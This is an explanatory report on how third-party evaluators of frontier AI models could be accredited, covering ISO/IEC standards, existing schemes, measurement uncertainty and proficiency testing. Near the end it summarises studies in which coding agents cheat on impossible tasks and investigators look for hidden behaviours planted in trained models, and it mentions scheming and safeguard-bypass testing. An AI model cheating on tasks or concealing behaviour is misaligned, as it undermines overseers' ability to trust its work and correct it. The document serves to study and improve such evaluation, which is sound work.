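# Accreditation and Standards for Third-Party AI Evaluators

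## What third-party evaluators do and what accreditation would add

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model or checks its developer's safety claims, and is independent of both the developer (the company that trains or releases the model) and the developer's customers. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an evaluator is competent and impartial for specific kinds of work. Medical laboratories and product-testing centres are commonly accredited, and some firms are accredited to certify a company's AI management system (its internal policies and procedures for AI). No established accreditation scheme yet covers the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

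Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have nonetheless promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the September accord behind the promise also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules. So would the auditor who wrote Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary calling for rules that stop careless firms from undercutting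 careful ones. Despite these commercial interests, the accord does leave the questions Desai lists unanswered.

### The terms, applied to one test

An evaluation is one particular measurement of what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. For example, an outside team might measure how much a model would help someone break into computer systems by giving it hacking exercises, such as finding a flaw in server software and writing code to exploit it, and counting the successes. The team may run the exercises both with and without the safeguards, because a model that refuses to help may still be capable of helping. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this arrangement for outside cybersecurity and biology testers.

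Suppose the developer also claims that its monitoring catches customers who use the model for attacks. To check this, the team has to read monitoring records, ask staff how they handle alerts, and compare the findings with written criteria. This wider check is an audit, and the hacking exercises become one piece of evidence in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses properties of a system or company. The frontier AI audit it describes does both, with deep access to non-public information.

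If an outside body then signs a statement that the system meets published requirements for resisting misuse, that statement is a certification. People can also hold certifications, and NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, uses the word for auditors' credentials. Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for testing, inspection, certification and any other procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements.

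Accreditation would assess whether the team itself is fit to do the work, which none of these procedures has to do. An accreditation body would check whether the staff can draw out a model's strongest hacking performance, whether they keep records that another team could follow, and whether anyone on the team owns shares in the developer. It would then grant accreditation for a stated scope, an exact list of the work it has checked. A team accredited for cyberattack tests could not use that accreditation to vouch for a biological-weapons test.

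Registration and licensing are legal permissions to practise, and several US laws and bills provide for government approval of evaluators. A state might register an evaluator once it files a name and pays a fee, or might require it to pass an examination before granting a licence. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "registered" alone whether anyone tested the evaluator's competence.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sorts third-party work into three categories by purpose. In confirmation, the outside team reruns the developer's own cyber tests or reviews whether they measure real attacking skill rather than puzzle-solving. In robustness work, the team uses its own methods and tries to bypass the safeguards. In supplementation, the team provides expertise or extra staff, for example by designing a specialist test, and the Forum describes this work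 as less about evaluating safety claims. An accreditation scheme would have to separate supplementation from the other two, since a firm that designed a developer's test is badly placed to judge it.

### The chain of trust

An insurer or government buyer who reads a report on the model cannot rerun the hacking exercises, so they rely on the evaluator's report and the checks behind it. A standard-setter defines the requirements for a competent evaluator and a sound evaluation, an accreditation body checks the evaluator against those requirements, and the evaluator checks the developer.

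Without written requirements, an accreditation body can check evaluators only against its own opinion. Frontier AI is close to this position now. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare, and Brundage and colleagues find that the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation are often implicit. If one team reports a low risk of cyberattack and another reports a high one, the reader cannot tell whether the teams disagree or measured different things.

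Where requirements exist but no accreditation body does, each reader has to judge each evaluator, mostly by reputation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, faced this problem in September 2026 after it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had singled out people at METR for close ties to the companies they would police. One of the lead outside investigators was married to a safety expert who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that the board appointment came after the investigation had ended. Both accounts may be accurate, but no one had the job of deciding whether a spouse's later board seat disqualifies an investigator.

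Without a third-party evaluator, the developer vouches for itself. Brundage and colleagues cite the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. By then, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Self-certification removed people who could have objected without risking their jobs, though it does not explain the crashes by itself.

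Readers cannot properly rely on a report if its evidence is withheld or if they think it shows more than it does. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose such redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Financial auditing has long had the second problem, since the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap" and propose assurance levels for AI audits partly to narrow it.

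The accreditation body also needs oversight. One proposal is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. The nonprofit would have government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation.

### Who evaluates frontier models now

Brundage and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on dedicated safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model covertly working against its developers), had 15 to 20. SecureBio tests for biological risks and Irregular for security risks. Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had far fewer resources. Both have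 tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The federal government has since built a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models under an executive order of 2 June 2026, but in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the President to publish it.

Until that autumn, outside teams mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this falls short because a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which the model's answers do not reveal. Embedded evaluators are meant to close that gap by working inside the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*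 (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), and Anthropic has no veto over its conclusions. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each partner plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an enormous sum for a field of a few hundred people.

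OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour and internals) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff on site for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In the Frontier Model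 Forum's terms, such work is supplementation, though OpenAI lists Goodfire's part alongside the independent assessments.

Assurance firms and contractors such as Schellman and Booz Allen make up a separate group. Their staff know how to examine internal controls and evidence, while evaluators at organizations like METR and Apollo know how models behave and how attackers exploit them. Desai concedes that neither background qualifies anyone to assess every part of an AI system.

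### Present practice against mature auditing

Brundage and colleagues compared AI auditing as practiced in January 2026 with the auditing they would like to see, along nine dimensions. They set this target themselves, drawing on aviation, financial auditing and other fields with a long history of audits. Several of them work for evaluators that stand to gain from it, and they relied on experience where published evidence was lacking. The last column of the table below updates the comparison to early December 2026.

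| Dimension | January 2026 | Target | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent; contracts decide the detail | Standard public reports with justified redactions | METR lists which important evidence it could not discuss; contracts still set the terms |
| Access | Mostly what any user gets | Comparable to a trusted internal engineer | Employee-like for METR at Anthropic; narrower at OpenAI |
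| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | Equal to or above other safety-critical fields | Engagements of weeks or months on site; few results yet |
| Standardisation | Emerging norms, bespoke contracts | Clear professional norms, backed by incentives | Proposed minimum conditions, not binding |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots | Constant checks; findings lapse as systems change | Embedded teams can follow training, but OpenAI's pilots have fixed terms |
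| Scope | Mainly model capabilities | The whole organisation | Some work on training, internal use and monitoring |
| Scale | A few willing developers | All frontier developers | Six companies have promised an auditor, voluntarily |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill | Access and income secure whatever the findings | No veto at Anthropic, but a right to redact; developers still choose |
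| Maturity of the field | A few specialists and government institutes | Many public and private evaluators with shared practices | Accenture and other large firms are entering |

Access and scope have progressed most. Accreditation depends most on standardisation, which has barely progressed. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a voluntary document that calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The gains in the other rows rest largely on individual agreements, which a developer could decline to renew.

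### What accreditation can and cannot vouch for

An evaluator can do good work without accreditation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though it depends on Anthropic for access. Specialists who know METR's record can judge how much weight to give such a finding. Accreditation would mainly help readers who can't make that judgment, such as an insurer with a report from a new firm.

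Accreditation could show the insurer that someone qualified had watched the cyberattack team work and found it competent at these tests. It could also show that the team had disclosed its ties to the developer and kept them within set limits, and that it follows a documented procedure, so that its results in March and September are comparable.

The insurer could not conclude from accreditation that the model is safe, because the accreditation body never examined the model and even a flawless evaluation gives only partial evidence about it. As Brundage and colleagues note, the worst behaviour that testers find sets a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A team that breaks through the safeguards has shown that they are weak, but if it fails, a better-funded attacker might still succeed. The developer may also change the system within days, leaving the report out of date. Finally, if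 the hacking exercises measure puzzle-solving rather than the ability to carry out real attacks, an accredited team's results will be reliable but will still measure only puzzle-solving.

NTIA warned in 2024 that accreditation could also severely limit the supply of evaluators if credentials are too strict or too few bodies control them. It suggested that openness about methods may be the most important check on quality. A shortage is a greater concern now, because there are only a few hundred specialists and six companies are due to hire by the end of December. Brundage and colleagues would reduce the problem with tiers and specialty endorsements, so that a small biology laboratory could qualify for the one kind of test it does well, but this only helps if buyers check which tests an evaluator is accredited for.

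## How an evaluator becomes accredited

An evaluator applies to an accreditation body, which checks the evaluator's staff, methods and finances against a published standard and then watches the evaluator work. Many countries have a single national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom. The procedure is decades old and is much the same for blood laboratories and lift inspection firms. Among AI assessors, the firms that certify AI management systems have gone furthest through it, so their experience is the best guide to how it would work for an evaluator of frontier models.

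### Which standard applies to which work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standards that accreditation bodies use. Each standard covers one kind of work.

| Standard | Who must meet it | What they do | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assess and accredit the organisations in the other rows | UKAS assessing a firm that certifies AI management systems |
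| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure a property of an item | Counting how many hacking exercises a model completes |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine something and judge whether it meets requirements | Judging whether a developer's misuse monitoring works as described |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Audit an organisation's policies and procedures | Certifying a developer to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard |
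| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Attest that a product meets requirements | Certifying that one model resists misuse to a published level |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of people | Examine individuals | Certifying an AI auditor |

A team that measures how well a model attacks computer systems is doing testing, so ISO/IEC 17025 fits it best. If the team also judges whether the developer's staff handle misuse alerts properly, that work is closer to inspection, which relies more on professional judgement. The frontier AI audit that Brundage and colleagues describe includes both and also examines how the whole company is run. An evaluator offering all of that would need either several accreditations or a new standard that combines them.

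Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation body may not offer the testing or certification that it accredits others to perform, or sell them advice on passing its assessment.

### From application to public listing

If the hacking team chooses ISO/IEC 17025, it sends the accreditation body its legal details, staff records, written procedures and proposed scope. The scope must be specific enough to check, which "AI cybersecurity" would not be. A usable entry might cover tests of whether a language-model agent can find and exploit flaws in web servers. It would also name the set of exercises, state the scoring rule, and name the harness (the tools, prompts, memory and control software through which the model works).

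Existing AI categories would not help much in defining an evaluator's scope. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that India's accreditation body for certifiers uses, reproduces the ISO/IEC rules on scope. These divide the work by technical field, such as computer vision, or by application, such as fraud detection. A buyer could not learn from either whether an evaluator can test for cyberattack ability. If the evaluator follows a certification scheme that someone else wrote, the accreditation body may need to examine the scheme too, as UKAS does under its *Accredited Certification of Competence Management Systems*.

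Document review comes next, and it is very literal. NABCB gives each clause its own row. The applicant writes down which of its documents meets the clause, and the assessors mark yes or no and add comments. The form has room for two rounds of replies. Among other things, a certifier of AI management systems must show that:

- it has a legally enforceable agreement with every client;
- commercial pressure does not compromise its decisions;
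- it gives its certification clients no advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management;
- people who have advised a client stay out of that client's audit, normally for two years;
- it has insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

An applicant's paperwork shows only what it intends to do, so assessors also visit its offices, interview staff and trace past results from the final report back to the raw records. They also witness the applicant's staff doing a real job for a client. UAF, another accreditation body, sets the number of jobs it witnesses by the complexity of the scope and tries to cover the whole scope in each accreditation cycle. For its AI management system project, UKAS witnessed assessments in the UK, the United States, China and India.

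Witnessing would be awkward at a frontier developer because the accreditation body's assessor would have to watch the hacking team work with an unreleased model, and the developer would have to agree. An assessor who could not see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October report, for example, could check how METR conducted the work but not its reasoning.

The assessors record each failure to meet a clause, and the applicant has to find the cause, correct it and send proof. Under ISO/IEC 17011, people who took no part in the assessment then decide on the application. They can grant the full scope, grant part of it or refuse. The accreditation body publishes the result with the exact scope and keeps inspecting the evaluator. In the UK, buyers can look up accredited certifiers through CertCheck, a UKAS service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025)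 lists CertCheck among the benefits of accreditation because it makes accredited firms easier to find.

ISO and IEC published the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for certifying companies to the standard nine months later, in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba, which received its own in May 2025. In September 2025, UKAS had seven applicants close to completion and another 12 in progress. By late November it had accredited its first certifier for the standard, the British company BSI, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025).

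ANAB started from the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 before ISO/IEC 42006, the standard specifically for certifiers of AI management systems, was published in July 2025. An accreditation body could start the same way with frontier evaluators, but until a specialised standard was published, two bodies might interpret the general rules quite differently.

### Testing ISO/IEC 17025 against a frontier model

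Frontier AI evaluators can already meet much of ISO/IEC 17025. The standard requires a laboratory to authorise staff for particular tasks, control its software, keep original records and deal with complaints. The laboratory's report must identify the item it tested and make clear that the results apply only to that item. The requirements on measurement are harder for evaluators to meet.

#### Validated methods

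A laboratory that uses a recognised standard method only has to show that it can perform the method properly. One that writes its own method has to validate it, which means gathering evidence that the method suits its purpose.

AI evaluators mostly write their own standards. For *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom interviewed people who assess AI systems for businesses, including Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence. She said that every time, she has to work out with the client what counts as a good result. The interviewees sell assessments and would benefit from a better-organised market, but their complaint matches what the Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues found for frontier models.

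The hacking team could still support the claim that the model completed these exercises. It could confirm that every exercise has a solution, check by hand that the scoring software accepts real break-ins and rejects fake ones, vary the prompts slightly to see whether the score changes sharply, and have skilled people attempt the exercises. But a buyer usually wants to know how much the model would help a real attacker against a defended company. To validate a claim about that, the team would need to compare its results with real attacks or with a trusted method for predicting them, and the field has no accepted reference method of that kind.

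AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions, make the problem worse. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that a repeatable test of an agent is very hard to build. If the client has not built the infrastructure for one, Brown can either attack the system to look for weaknesses, or test small components and then judge whether the whole is probably safe. That judgment looks more like inspection than testing, so accrediting it under ISO/IEC 17020 would be more honest than presenting it as a laboratory measurement.

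#### Measurement uncertainty

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a testing laboratory to evaluate how far its result could be from the true value. For hacking exercises, part of this uncertainty comes from sampling. Suppose a model attempts 50 exercises once each and completes 20, a success rate of 40%. If the exercises are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 26% to 54%.

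A model's result can change from one attempt to the next, so the team might repeat each exercise. The variance of a single attempt, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, is the sum of B, the variance from some exercises being harder than others, and W, the variance from chance when the model repeats the same exercise. With n exercises and k attempts at each, the standard error is √((B + W/k) / n). If B is 0.16, W is 0.08 and there are 50 exercises, going from one attempt to ten lowers the standard error only from 6.9 points to 5.8, because repeating the same exercises doesn't reduce the error from B.

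The team could also claim only to have measured the model's performance on these 50 exercises. B then drops out of the formula, and ten attempts lower the error from 4 points to 1.3. The stated uncertainty is less than a quarter of that for the broader claim, although the data are the same. An accreditation assessor would therefore have to check which claim the team's error bars apply to.

Neither figure includes the uncertainty from elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. A better harness might raise the score from 40% to 60%, and an evaluator could not predict that from the results on the 50 exercises. When a laboratory cannot calculate an uncertainty rigorously, ISO/IEC 17025 allows an estimate based on theory or experience. Evaluators can use that allowance, but experience with last year's models is a weak basis for estimating how much a better harness would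 raise the scores of this year's models.

#### Traceable results

A laboratory can trace the reading on its scales through a chain of calibrations to the definition of the kilogram. Where no such unit exists, it can trace results to a certified reference material or an agreed reference method. Frontier AI evaluation has no such unit, material or method. Evaluators can record the model version, prompts and full logs so that another team can repeat the evaluation. But even if the second team repeats it exactly, both teams could be using a harness that understates the model's ability.

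A frozen open-weight model, an unchanging copy of a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, could fill part of the gap. The team would run its exercises on the same copy every month. If the score changed by more than chance would explain, the team would know that its own set-up had drifted. This check works only up to the frozen model's level of ability, because a harness that gets the most out of a weak model may still limit a stronger one's performance. The exercises also become less useful once their solutions leak into training data, because a new model may recall the solutions instead of working them out.

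#### Models that change within weeks

A laboratory that tests drinking water vouches only for the sample it tested, since tomorrow's water may differ from today's. Someone else decides how often to take a new sample. Frontier evaluators can limit their reports in the same way, by naming the model version and safeguards they tested.

Evaluators have to change their methods as models change, and ordinary accreditation is badly suited to that. A scope that names a particular harness may be obsolete within months. Accreditation bodies already offer some laboratories a flexible scope. They approve the laboratory's procedure for changing and validating its methods, and the laboratory can then make changes within agreed limits without reapplying. A frontier evaluator would need a flexible scope from the start. The accreditation body would in effect be vouching for the evaluator's judgement about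 new methods, so it would need assessors skilled enough to check that judgement.

### What the existing AI schemes accredit

#### ISO/IEC 42006

Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 42006 together with ISO/IEC 17021-1 to assess firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 covers matters such as how much time an audit needs, follow-up audits and the withdrawal of certificates, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, but technical knowledge of the client's activity can be spread across the team. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

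When UKAS accredited BSI, it confirmed that BSI is competent, impartial and consistent at certifying management systems. A certificate from BSI shows that a developer manages AI through a documented system, but BSI can issue one without measuring what any of the developer's models can do. Sensiba, which sells these certifications, concedes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether an agent's safeguards work.

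#### CREST

CREST, an international non-profit for the cybersecurity industry, opened its Security Testing of AI accreditation on 25 August 2026 to security firms that test systems built on generative AI. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST assesses a firm's expertise, testing methods, quality controls, tools, evaluation of AI-specific risks and standards of evidence. The scheme covers the whole system around the model, including its data sources, memory, plugins and connections to other software. Tarre's *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (2026) says the aim is to give buyers a recognised way to judge such firms. An earlier CREST module, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, deals with testers' own use of AI.

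Of the current schemes, CREST's is the closest to the hacking team's work because it examines whether people can carry out technical tests. But it covers how an attacker could break into an AI system, while the hacking team measures how much an AI system would help an attacker break into something else. A firm could therefore be excellent at the work CREST accredits and have no experience of getting a model to attack as well as it can.

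#### The AICPA-AIUC offering

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) represents US accountants, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents. In October 2026 they launched a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai explains that the offering pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants report on a company's security and related controls, with certification to AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. AIUC-1 includes quarterly technical tests.

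The AIUC-1 certificate covers a product. KPMG (2026), for instance, obtained one for a single platform, aIQ Capture, after more than 900 technical tests. Audit firms need a separate AIUC-1 accreditation to take part. Schellman (2026), the first firm accredited, said in February that AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the report. Schellman's accreditation is therefore weak evidence that the firm could run the technical tests itself.

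AIUC also has more roles than the ISO system would allow one accreditation body. It owns the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. As an insurer, it has a reason to be strict because it may have to pay when a certified agent causes damage, but it also earns more when more customers seek certificates. The AICPA is also revising its SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

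### People, processes or firms: the UK comparison

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. The options were meant for a large and varied market of 524 companies that generates about £1 billion a year in economic value. Most of that market has nothing to do with frontier models.

Certifying people would let firms show that their staff have the right skills. The UK government favoured this in the near term, although it thought it was too early for a professional register because nobody had agreed which skills an AI assessor needs. Certifying processes, such as a firm's method for auditing bias, would make services more consistent. But firms often combine methods to suit each client, and the government feared that a certificate would imply expert agreement where there is none and make methods harder to update. Accrediting firms would give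 buyers a recognised mark, but the government found too few standards to accredit against and too much variety among services for one set of requirements.

Starting by certifying individuals is reasonable for the market as a whole. It suits frontier evaluation less well, because the result depends on a team, its harness, its computing budget and its access to the model. Even for management systems, the rules in NABCB's form state that one person might not have all the competences an audit needs. A certified expert could also leave the firm soon after a buyer chose it. The government's objection that there is too much variety for accreditation is weaker when the scope is one kind of test.

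A consortium chaired by BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, launched in June 2026 as part of the government's plan. Its first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need from clients, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026). techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, expects AI auditing to be the first job with a professional certificate. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, and the UK AI Security Institute lead related work on measurement. This work could matter more to frontier evaluators than the certificates because it might produce the reference methods that ISO/IEC 17025 relies on.

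Certification of individuals has also advanced outside the consortium. In 2025 the government could find no AI assurance certificate from a UKAS-accredited organisation. On 18 August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB, a certification company, to certify people who set up or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). Like BSI's, this accreditation concerns ISO/IEC 42001 and does not cover testing models.

### A path from provisional to full accreditation

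Cyberattack testing would be a good first domain for accreditation. A break-in usually either works or fails, so scoring takes less expert judgement than it does for biological weapons. Testers can build realistic practice networks without endangering anyone, and CREST already has experience assessing people who do similar work.

An evaluator could first receive provisional recognition. To get it, the evaluator would list the tests it wants recognised, disclose its ties to developers and complete a document review like NABCB's. The accreditation body would then check a sample of its answers. A study of technology accreditation for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes such mixed approaches, which combine verified self-assessment with formal third-party accreditation. The evaluator would have to label every report it issued "provisional", and the status should expire after perhaps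 a year.

To go further, the evaluator would have to let assessors witness a real evaluation. Accreditation for AIUC-1 already works roughly like this. Sensiba held provisional accreditation while assessors were witnessing one of its audits, and announced full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026).

Full accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 should wait until evaluators share some exercises and frozen reference models and have compared results in proficiency tests, where several teams examine the same item. Accreditation would cover only the tests listed in its scope, though a flexible scope would let the evaluator update them. An evaluator that wanted to add biology would start again with provisional recognition in that domain.

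Qualified assessors would probably be the accreditation body's scarcest resource. UKAS hired outside specialists for its AI management system project, but the few hundred people who understand frontier evaluations mostly work for evaluators, developers or government institutes. A scheme would have to borrow some of them and keep them from judging their employers' competitors. It could not do all this by 31 December, when six companies are due to have hired auditors, so those auditors could have at most provisional recognition by then.

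### Would accreditation shut out small evaluators?

Academics and small non-profits have good reason to worry about fees and paperwork. In 2024, NTIA warned in general terms about the danger of strict credentials. The UK government cites a 2021 survey about Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the cost. This shows that a slow and expensive procedure can deter the organisations it is meant to help, but Common Criteria certifies products rather than evaluators, so the survey is no basis for predicting how many AI evaluators would give up on accreditation.

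Some rules would burden small evaluators more than the fees would. If a frontier scheme copied the insurance rule from ISO/IEC 42006, a non-profit with 20 staff would need cover in proportion to the turnover of some of the world's largest companies. ISO/IEC 17025 has no such rule, which is another reason to prefer it for testing. CREST requires applicants to hold its accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) or apply for it at the same time. A university group that studies models but does not sell penetration tests would still have to qualify as a penetration tester.

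The list of organisations in current schemes gives this worry some support. UKAS's first seven applicants were established certification and assurance firms, including BSI, Intertek and Schellman. By March 2026, BSI had accreditations from three national bodies for the same standard (BSI, 2026). This evidence is limited, however, because these schemes accredit auditing work that universities and groups like METR rarely offer.

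Newcomers are also at a disadvantage without accreditation. Brown told Fathom that clients cannot tell which assessors can do the work, and Fathom found that large companies call one of a handful of well-known names. A good new laboratory loses work to them however low its costs are. For this reason, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, include accreditation among twelve measures by which governments could help outside evaluators grow.

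Whether accreditation helps or harms small evaluators will therefore depend on its design. The specialty endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose would help them. Governments could pay the first assessment fee for non-profits, as a small addition to funds like the UK's £11 million for new assurance methods. An accredited evaluator could also bring in an academic group for specialist work and take responsibility for checking it, so that the academics would not need their own accreditation.

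Accreditation should also not be required for research. A graduate student who finds a way around a model's safeguards can publish the prompts and let others repeat the attack, so readers do not have to rely on the student's credentials. A buyer or government has most reason to require accreditation when an evaluator reports that a model is acceptable based on secret evidence, because readers then have to rely on the evaluator's credentials.

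## How to test whether an evaluator is competent

An accreditation body can learn a little about an evaluator's competence from degrees, certificates and job histories, but it learns more by setting the evaluator a problem whose answer the body already knows. Chemistry laboratories are tested this way with samples of known composition, and AI researchers test investigators on models that contain a deliberately planted flaw. Both methods could work for frontier evaluators, but a carelessly designed test could pass a weak evaluator or fail a strong one.

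### Three kinds of competence

The hacking team needs someone who knows cyberattacks well enough to tell which flaws real attackers exploit and whether an exercise resembles a defended network or a puzzle. The team also needs skill at elicitation, much of which consists of reading the logs of failed attempts and working out whether the model couldn't do the task or merely got stuck on a badly configured tool. If the team also audits the developer's monitoring, it needs assurance skills: sampling records without letting the developer influence which ones are chosen, checking that an internal control works in practice, and judging when there is enough evidence.

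A gap in each skill leads to a different mistake. A team that knows little about security may measure puzzle-solving very precisely. A team that is poor at elicitation will report that a dangerous model is weak. A team with no assurance skill may accept fifty monitoring records that the developer picked.

An evaluation's result can depend heavily on elicitation. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI auditors tried to provoke coding agents into cheating on impossible tasks, and a panel of other models scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditor could base its scenarios on a real codebase, the average score for one pair of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When the auditor could instead read records of the target's earlier test runs, the score for one pair rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise also appeared when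 the auditor saw only the abstract of the paper describing the earlier test. The target models stayed the same, so teams that each tried only one set-up could have reported very different levels of cheating.

Having good tools does not make an evaluator competent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI investigator could find hidden behaviours in 56 specially trained models. With ordinary chat access, the investigator named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Three extra prompting techniques made almost no difference when it had to apply them unaided, but success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a helper model generated many varied prompts for the same techniques. An accreditation form that recorded only which techniques an evaluator has would show no difference between these two set-ups.

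One qualification could not sensibly cover all three skills, because people learn them in different careers and an exam that tested virology, agent engineering and audit sampling would be shallow on each. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single organisation may lack the necessary breadth and suggest subcontracting or consortia. An accreditation body would then have to assess the combined team, including whoever resolves disagreements between the specialists.

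The skills also differ in how well they transfer. Someone who can sample monitoring records for cyber misuse can probably do it for biological misuse, but knowing server software doesn't help someone judge a virology protocol. Elicitation falls in between. When Slater and colleagues tested for flattery and for compliance with harmful instructions, the extra material that had changed the cheating scores so much had no consistent effect. Success in eliciting one behaviour is therefore weak evidence of success with another.

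An accreditation body should therefore grant scope by domain. If the hacking team wanted to add biology, it would have to prove its biological knowledge and repeat the elicitation test on biological tasks, but it could keep its existing credit for assurance. Even biology may be too broad a domain. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that some work on biological risk requires classified data and security clearance, but much of it, such as measuring how well a model helps troubleshoot laboratory methods, does not. A small university group could qualify for the unclassified part alone.

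### Proficiency tests

In a proficiency test, an organiser gives several evaluators the same item and compares each result with an assigned value, which is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. For the hacking team, the item could be a frozen open-weight model and a fixed set of exercises. The usual score is:

z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* (2024), a leaflet for laboratories, gives the conventional interpretation of scores. An absolute value of 2 or less is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more calls for action.

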